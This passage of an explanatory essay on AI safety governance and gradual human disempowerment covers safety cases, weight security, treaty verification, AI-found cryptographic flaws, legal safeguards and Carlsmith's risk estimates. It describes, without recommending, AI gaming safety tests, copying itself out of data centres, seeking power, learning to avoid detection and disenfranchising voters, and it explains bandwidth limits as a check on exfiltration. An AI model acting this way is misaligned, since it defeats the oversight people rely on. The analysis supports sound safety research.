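World models are still mostly a research topic. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn models that make predictions and allow formal checks, and points to early results in which researchers could measure a model's error. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey citing 163 works, warns that accurate predictions don't make a model safe. An agent can also go wrong because of what it remembers, how it judges a plan or what it learns afterwards. Ammann expects that as AI does more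 of the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check very carefully.

### Arguing from evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It doesn't require a mathematical definition of harm, so in most settings it suits AI better than proof does. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. Railways, hospitals and armed forces have used versions of it since.

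A badly made safety case can be worse than none. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but it was what engineers call "paper safety". Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that it was full of errors and that the people preparing it had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

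Feakins and colleagues think safety cases for AI could fail in the same way. Aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout their design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. AI developers have mostly started with a finished model and argued that it is safe because they could not find anything wrong with it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) also points out that safety cases work best for systems with stable designs and known ways of failing, which modern AI systems lack.

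In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing the most advanced kinds of training. But it treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

Without outside review, readers of two Anthropic risk reports would have been too confident in the company's arguments. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, did not think the company had adequately supported this conclusion. METR's review of the August edition, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk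 from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR could reach these judgements because Anthropic showed it private data. The public has to rely on METR, since Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. In its October assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR noted that much of the evidence it had to leave out could be interpreted in several ways, so outsiders can't check whether they would have interpreted it as METR did. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that there may not be much to verify yet. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to undermine human control, and models may have learned to game the existing tests.

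### Guarding the models

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up a terabyte. A thief with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in about 13 minutes. If the data centre limited all outgoing traffic to a megabyte a second, the theft would take more than 11 days, and someone might notice it in time to stop it. The same limit would slow down an AI that tried to copy itself out.

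Thieves have other routes, and Nevo and colleagues (2024), at the research organisation RAND, listed 38 of them, including bribing staff. They thought companies would need their government's help to keep out the most capable states. Attackers are also getting better tools. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies warned in an open letter in August that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI.

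Better security would make it easier to slow down AI development, as Christiano argued when he proposed pausing until companies could protect their algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that the United States might be able to regulate the most advanced AI on its own for a while, without a treaty, if it kept its lead by controlling chip exports and guarding its weights very well. That was more plausible when Chinese models were further behind. Security also does nothing about models whose makers give the weights away. It protects the owner's control of a model, which may not be the public's, and even perfect security would not stop a ministry from handing its decisions to the model.

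### Checking on a rival

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides treaty verification into two tasks: confirming that a country's declared AI work is what it claims to be, and confirming that the country isn't doing more in secret. At declared sites, much of the first task is accounting for how the chips were used. For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If a country declares work that needs 6 million, and power meters show that the chips were busy throughout, inspectors would want to know what the other 1.2 million were used for.

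Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to gather such evidence. Chips could keep secure logs of their own activity. Devices attached from outside could record the data passing between chips, and others could measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. Governments could start using these fairly soon, but it is unclear how well they would work against a state whose staff were loyal or frightened. Until engineers have done much more research and testing, a determined state could probably defeat the devices.

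The United States and China have only begun to talk about AI, so research on verification is worth funding before they need it. Verification carries risks, because inspectors could steal secrets, and whoever can monitor every large data centre has a great deal of power. It also covers only work that uses thousands of chips for months, and checks only whether a country obeys a technical rule. Both countries could obey a limit on the computing power used in training and still automate their civil services with the models they already had.

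### When the mathematics turns out to be weaker

Most encryption relies on the belief that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. The widely used RSA system, for example, depends on the difficulty of finding which two prime numbers were multiplied to get a very large number. Nobody has proved that this is hard, but people trust RSA because experts have tried for decades to find a fast way to do it and failed.

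On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not say which systems were affected. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so the cryptography's security guarantees were always weaker than people thought.

Other guarantees depend on encryption. It protects model weights, and a chip that logged its activity for treaty inspectors would need it to show that nobody had altered the log. Two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 attempts will both fail about once in a million if their failures are independent, but could fail together as often as once in 1,000 if they rely on the same broken encryption.

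The response has been orderly so far, mainly because a replacement had already been designed and agreed on. The US standards agency, NIST, began looking for encryption that could withstand quantum computers in 2016 and published its first standards in 2024. These standards use different mathematics, so they also avoid the newly found weaknesses. The companies told the government about the weaknesses before they told the public. On 2 December the government urged organisations to switch sooner, and Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft were among the eight companies that backed it the same day, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own switch, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

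The replacement systems also depend on unproven assumptions. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic researchers, using Claude, had seriously weakened HAWK, a signature scheme proposed for the same transition. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes a separate Anthropic paper on theoretical weaknesses in two of the new algorithms. The weaknesses are not serious enough for anyone to stop using either algorithm. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks there could be no better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, as long as it doesn't break all of them. People are already replacing the old systems and can still choose among the new ones.

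It is too early to call this a success. Johnson reports that neither the companies nor the government has revealed whether the flaws weaken the affected standards or break them completely, and alarming rumours have spread in the absence of that information. New encryption also can't protect messages that somebody has already recorded. But the episode suggests that a guarantee should come with a plan for its failure, and that the plan may help against a danger its designers didn't have in mind.

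### A hundred safe systems

Even if every AI system in a country came with a valid proof that it met its specification, people could still lose their influence, because gradual disempowerment doesn't require any AI to disobey. Guarantees about separate systems also don't guarantee that the systems will work well together. Suppose 100 agencies each use software that provably sends no more than 50 disputed cases a day to human reviewers. The agencies share 20 reviewers, who can each study 20 cases a day. Every agency's software meets its specification, but up to 5,000 cases could arrive each day and the reviewers have time for only 400.

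Dalrymple and colleagues recommend specifying how a whole system should behave when its parts are hard to define. Engineers can specify that a driverless car must not hit anyone, for example, even if they can't define what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly. A specification for the government as a whole could require that people keep their influence, but that is far vaguer than not hitting anyone, and officials can easily game a measurable substitute. If the law required them to overrule 5 percent of the software's decisions, they could pick the 5 percent that mattered least.

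Good guarantees could even speed up the handover. ARIA hopes to make AI safe to use in fields that now need a person to oversee it. That could do a lot of good, but it would also remove one of the best practical reasons for keeping those people. Ammann, who co-wrote the original disempowerment paper with Kulveit, lists this among the programme's open problems, asking whether institutions can absorb the technology without losing the channels through which people hold them accountable.

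### Rights, reserved decisions and shares

People could try to guarantee their influence directly by law, most obviously through a constitutional right. But the effect of such a right depends heavily on enforcement. In 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment forbade American states to deny anyone the vote because of race. Southern states got around it with literacy tests, poll taxes and violence, and in 1964 fewer than 7 percent of Black adults in Mississippi were registered to vote. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended the tests and sent in federal officials, and within about three years a majority were registered. The right had existed for 95 years, but until then nobody with enough power had been willing to enforce it.

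A law can also reserve certain decisions for humans. Since 2018, EU data protection law has given people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that seriously affect them, with exceptions for contracts, consent and cases that another law allows. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender formally makes the final decision. This is encouraging because it means that a human's formal approval need not exempt a decision from the law. The exceptions are a bigger weakness than nominal human approval, since a government that wants to automate an office can pass a law allowing it.

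Another option is to give everyone a share in the companies that own the AI. Russia tried something similar in 1992, when it issued nearly 150 million vouchers that citizens could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply or handed them to funds that collapsed, and a few businessmen soon controlled many of the most valuable firms, partly through later sales that the government rigged in their favour. Banning the sale of shares would stop people from selling them cheaply, but shareholders would still need a court to make the company pay and somebody to carry out the court's order.

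Today police, officials and bank staff carry out court orders, and a government that ignored the courts would risk strikes, unpaid taxes and disobedient soldiers. If machines did all of this work, rights would protect people only if the machines followed the law even when their owners or commanders didn't. Technical guarantees could help. For example, engineers might prove that a police robot will refuse to clear a square without a valid court order. That would restore some of the protection that people in Leipzig had in 1989 because soldiers could refuse to shoot.

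The software could also require several independent people to approve any change to it. Using the master key for the internet's address system already requires at least three of the seven officers assigned to a site to take part. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar rule for treaty enforcement, so that no single party could shut down another's chips. For an automated police force or payments system, parliament, the courts and an elected public body could each hold a key.

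A government that controls the factories can get around these locks by building new robots without them, or by appointing loyal judges to sign the orders. Key-holders would need their own inspectors and enough public support to deter the government from cheating. They are much more likely to get both if people set up the system while the government still depends on their work and taxes.

Making such rules hard to change protects them from a bad government, but it also preserves any mistakes in them. Germany's constitution handles this fairly well by forbidding any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, while leaving almost everything else to later voters. A similar clause could protect people's power to take decisions back from AI without permanently fixing which decisions they hand over.

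## Estimates of the odds and what drives them

Researchers have estimated the risk from AI many times, and their answers range from less than one in a million to 95 percent. But most of these estimates are about AI that seizes power or kills people, and very few are about people gradually handing power to it.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The most detailed early calculation is by Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written while he worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He asked how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 by seeking power in ways nobody intended. He split the question into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true:

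1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best people at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy, and that makes plans and understands what power could do for it (65 percent).
2. People have strong incentives to build it (80 percent).
3. It is much harder to build such AI so that it doesn't seek power in unintended ways than to build AI that does but still looks attractive to use (40 percent).
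4. Some of the AI in use seeks power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion in damage (65 percent).
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40 percent).
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5 percent. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. By May 2022 he had raised his own estimate to more than 10 percent.

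The first two premises now look close to certain, since AI agents have solved famous mathematical problems and broken into other organisations' computers. Setting both to 100 percent and leaving the rest unchanged gives an overall estimate of about 10 percent. But the other figures would probably change too, because Carlsmith expected researchers to have up to 50 years to make progress on alignment, and they have had about five.

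### Where society's response comes in

The fifth premise covers the failure of correction, Carlsmith's term for noticing that an AI is seeking power and stopping it. Correction can be as easy as shutting down a system that tried to open a Bitcoin wallet. It would be much harder if the AI had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers.

Carlsmith didn't think a catastrophe required a fast takeoff or a single AI far ahead of the others. A faster takeoff would still make correction harder, because people would have less time to learn from failures and because a developer a few months ahead would have a much bigger advantage.

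He expected warning shots but doubted they would be enough. People might notice a problem and be unable to solve it, or solve it only on the surface. Like Christiano, he worried that AI would learn to avoid getting caught, so warnings could become rarer while the danger grew. Some companies or governments might also know the risk and go ahead anyway.

An AI that sought power would have to compete with people and other AI systems. It might need money, computers, factories or human helpers, and by then people would probably have much better defences than in 2021, some of them run by AI. However, people could lose power without any single AI winning. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees have very little say in what happens to them, even though no one human rules the world.

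Serious failures could also set off wider feedback loops, such as product recalls, new laws and even international bans. Carlsmith notes that nuclear accidents led some countries to use much less nuclear power, and that people have mostly refrained from human cloning. Such measures could be enough, but only if they changed something basic, such as how hard alignment is or how many people are willing to take the risk. His 40 percent estimate takes all of this into account.

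Society's response also affects the fourth premise. One of Carlsmith's main reasons for doubting that AI would cause a trillion dollars of damage was that people might respond properly to earlier, smaller failures.

### Changing one number

The five premises other than correction multiply to about 12.8 percent. The total is therefore 12.8 percent times the chance that correction fails:

| Chance that correction fails | Whose estimate | Total with Carlsmith's other figures |
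|---|---|---|
| 5% | Superforecasters, 2023 | 0.6% |
| 20% | Leopold Aschenbrenner | 2.6% |
| 40% | Carlsmith | 5.1% |
| 95% | Daniel Kokotajlo | 12.2% |

Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. Using their more optimistic estimate for correction cuts Carlsmith's total to an eighth of its value, while using Kokotajlo's more pessimistic one more than doubles it. Even if correction were certain to fail, the total would be only 12.8 percent, because one of the other premises could still be false.

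The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, at 80, 90 and 58 percent. They gave the last three much lower probabilities than he did, at 25, 5 and 40 percent. So they thought dangerous AI was more likely than he did, but that people would probably deal with it.

### When multiplying misleads

The superforecasters' six figures multiply to about 0.2 percent, but their estimate for the whole argument was 1 percent. Part of the gap may arise because the median answers to six questions don't necessarily multiply to the median answer for all six together. People may also easily misjudge premises that depend on one another.

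Suppose governments are equally likely to be competent or incompetent. If they are incompetent, the trillion-dollar failure has a 95 percent chance of happening, and correction then fails 75 percent of the time. If they are competent, the figures are 35 and 5 percent. These average out to 65 and 40 percent, the same as Carlsmith's. But the failure would be evidence of incompetence, raising the probability that governments were incompetent from 50 to 73 percent. The chance that correction then failed would be 56 percent instead of 40, and the total would rise from 5.1 to 7.2 percent. Dependence can also lower the total, for example if a disaster on that scale frightened governments into acting.

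The number of premises also affects the estimate. Someone who gives each premise at most a 90 percent chance can't get a total above about 53 percent from six premises, or 28 percent from twelve. Carlsmith warned about this and checked his result with a three-premise version, which also came to about 5 percent. But he also noted that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to happen.

Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, objects that breaking the route to catastrophe into steps may bias people towards low estimates. He would rather ask what it would take to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The choice can change the estimate a lot, because an outcome that requires every one of several steps looks unlikely when people are only moderately confident in each. For example, the optimists' four premises gave only a 41 percent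 chance of success at 80 percent each.

The biggest problem with applying Carlsmith's six premises to gradual disempowerment is that they exclude cases in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people or causes a catastrophe without seeking power. If AI reliably obeyed its owners, his third premise would be false and the world would count as safe in his calculation, even though people in general could still lose their influence. One reviewer of his report asked for more attention to the possibility that people would voluntarily hand power to AI. Sienicki and Sienicki's definition of permanent disempowerment is more suitable because it doesn't require a catastrophe along the way.

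### Critch's additional 50 percent

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (October 2024), Critch estimated a 35 percent chance that people would lose control of one of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems and die out as a result. He gave an additional 50 percent chance that they would survive that stage but gradually cede control to AGI and die out anyway, which left a 15 percent chance of survival. If people do survive the first stage, the chance that they die out through the gradual route is therefore 50 ÷ 65, or about 77 percent.

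Critch expected people to cede control mostly between 2030 and 2040. As in his production web scenario, the industries that machines need would grow until they could run without people, while those that serve only people, such as health care and farming, would shrink. Pollution, shortages or war would then drive humans extinct. Obedient AI wouldn't prevent this, because some of its owners wouldn't mind. He thought the best hope was a worldwide commitment to protect the industries that serve people, and he co-founded a health care company partly for that reason.

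He doesn't break the 50 percent down, so it is hard to check. If the 77 percent depended on four separate steps all happening, each would need a probability of about 94 percent, which seems far too confident. But if people had to avoid an irreversible mistake every year for 20 years, a 7 percent risk each year, which is much easier to believe, would produce the same 77 percent.

Critch's figure is also for extinction. Christiano and Shulman object that loyal machines wouldn't let their owners suffocate. That is a good reason to lower Critch's figure, but a weaker reason to lower the chance of disempowerment, since people could survive for a very long time with no say in how the world is run. In Critch's gradual scenario, people lose control before they die, so disempowerment must be at least as likely as extinction.

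### What surveys ask

Few surveys include a direct question about gradual loss of influence. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes passively ceding control in its definition of losing control, but reports that experts disagree greatly about the likelihood. In February 2026, 59 people working on AI safety and related risks gave a median estimate of 25 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 percent. The question combined the two outcomes, and some respondents said they wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if human values still shaped it. Because the respondents had chosen to work on such risks, their estimates are probably higher than those of experts in general.

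For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, in spring 2023. After eight weeks of reading and argument, the worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. One of the main disagreements was over how well society would respond.

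In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count as such a restriction because the company had already released them.

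The same experts gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause a disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. If it did, they gave a one-in-four chance that the disaster would happen by 2031. That works out at roughly a 16 percent chance by 2031, so the typical expert seems to expect a government to restrict a model before any such disaster.

A single restriction is a low bar, though. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports that only 5 percent of the foreign policy experts surveyed expected regulators, courts and other domestic institutions to keep up with AI. More than 70 percent thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change, but gradual disempowerment might never cause such an accident.

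### What separates high estimates from low ones

A simple model helps to compare the main disagreements. Let T be the number of years in which people can still respond, L the length of each attempt in years, and p the chance that an attempt works. If the attempts are independent, the chance that they all fail is

(1 − p)^(T/L).

All the inputs in this example are invented. Suppose AI will be able to do most jobs in 5 years, and people will keep enough power to act for another 10. Each attempt to prevent disempowerment takes 5 years and has a 40 percent chance of working. That leaves time for three attempts, and the chance that all three fail is about 22 percent. The table changes one assumption at a time, starting with the one that matters most.

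| Disagreement | Optimistic assumption | Pessimistic assumption | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long people keep the power to act | 40 years after AI can do most jobs | No time after that | 1% to 60% |
| Speed of progress | 15 years until AI can do most jobs, then 15 more to act | 1 year, then 4 more | 5% to 60% |
| Strength of competition | 60% chance that an attempt works | 20% chance | 6% to 51% |
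| Visibility of harm | 3 years per attempt | 7½ years per attempt | 8% to 36% |

Slightly different inputs could easily swap the middle two rows. There is better support for ranking the power to act first. Both of Rosenberg and colleagues' groups thought there was about a 90 percent chance of AI that could outdo people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics' date would give people centuries to correct their mistakes, while the worried group's would give them less than 20 years.

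Experts give higher odds of catastrophe when they assume faster AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert gave a 2 percent chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 was slow, and 10 percent if it was rapid. Both optimists and pessimists said that fast progress would leave less time to adapt. These estimates are for mass deaths, however, and gradual disempowerment depends more on how quickly people adopt AI than on how quickly it improves.

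Competition also raises estimates of the odds of disempowerment, because it makes people less willing to act on a danger they already see. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of national security professionals by the American think tank IST, 61 percent put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the maximum they would accept for continuing to pursue American leadership in AI. If the United States continues anyway, better evidence of danger may not change much. An agreement that China and the United States could both verify would lower the estimates.

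Visible harm from AI usually lowers the estimated odds of disempowerment, but it can also be a bad sign. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for the questions most informative about the risk of extinction from AI. For superforecasters, the most informative was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response. The second most informative was whether there would be an "administrative disempowerment warning shot", such as AI systems preventing at least 5 percent of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely if such a warning shot happened as if it didn't. They apparently expected it to reveal more danger than it would prompt people to remove.

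Visibility comes last in the table only because, in the model, people eventually notice the harm and start to respond. In the city where planning officers retire one by one and every report is accurate, people might never make a first attempt to respond. The chance of failure would then be close to 100 percent, however slowly AI improved.
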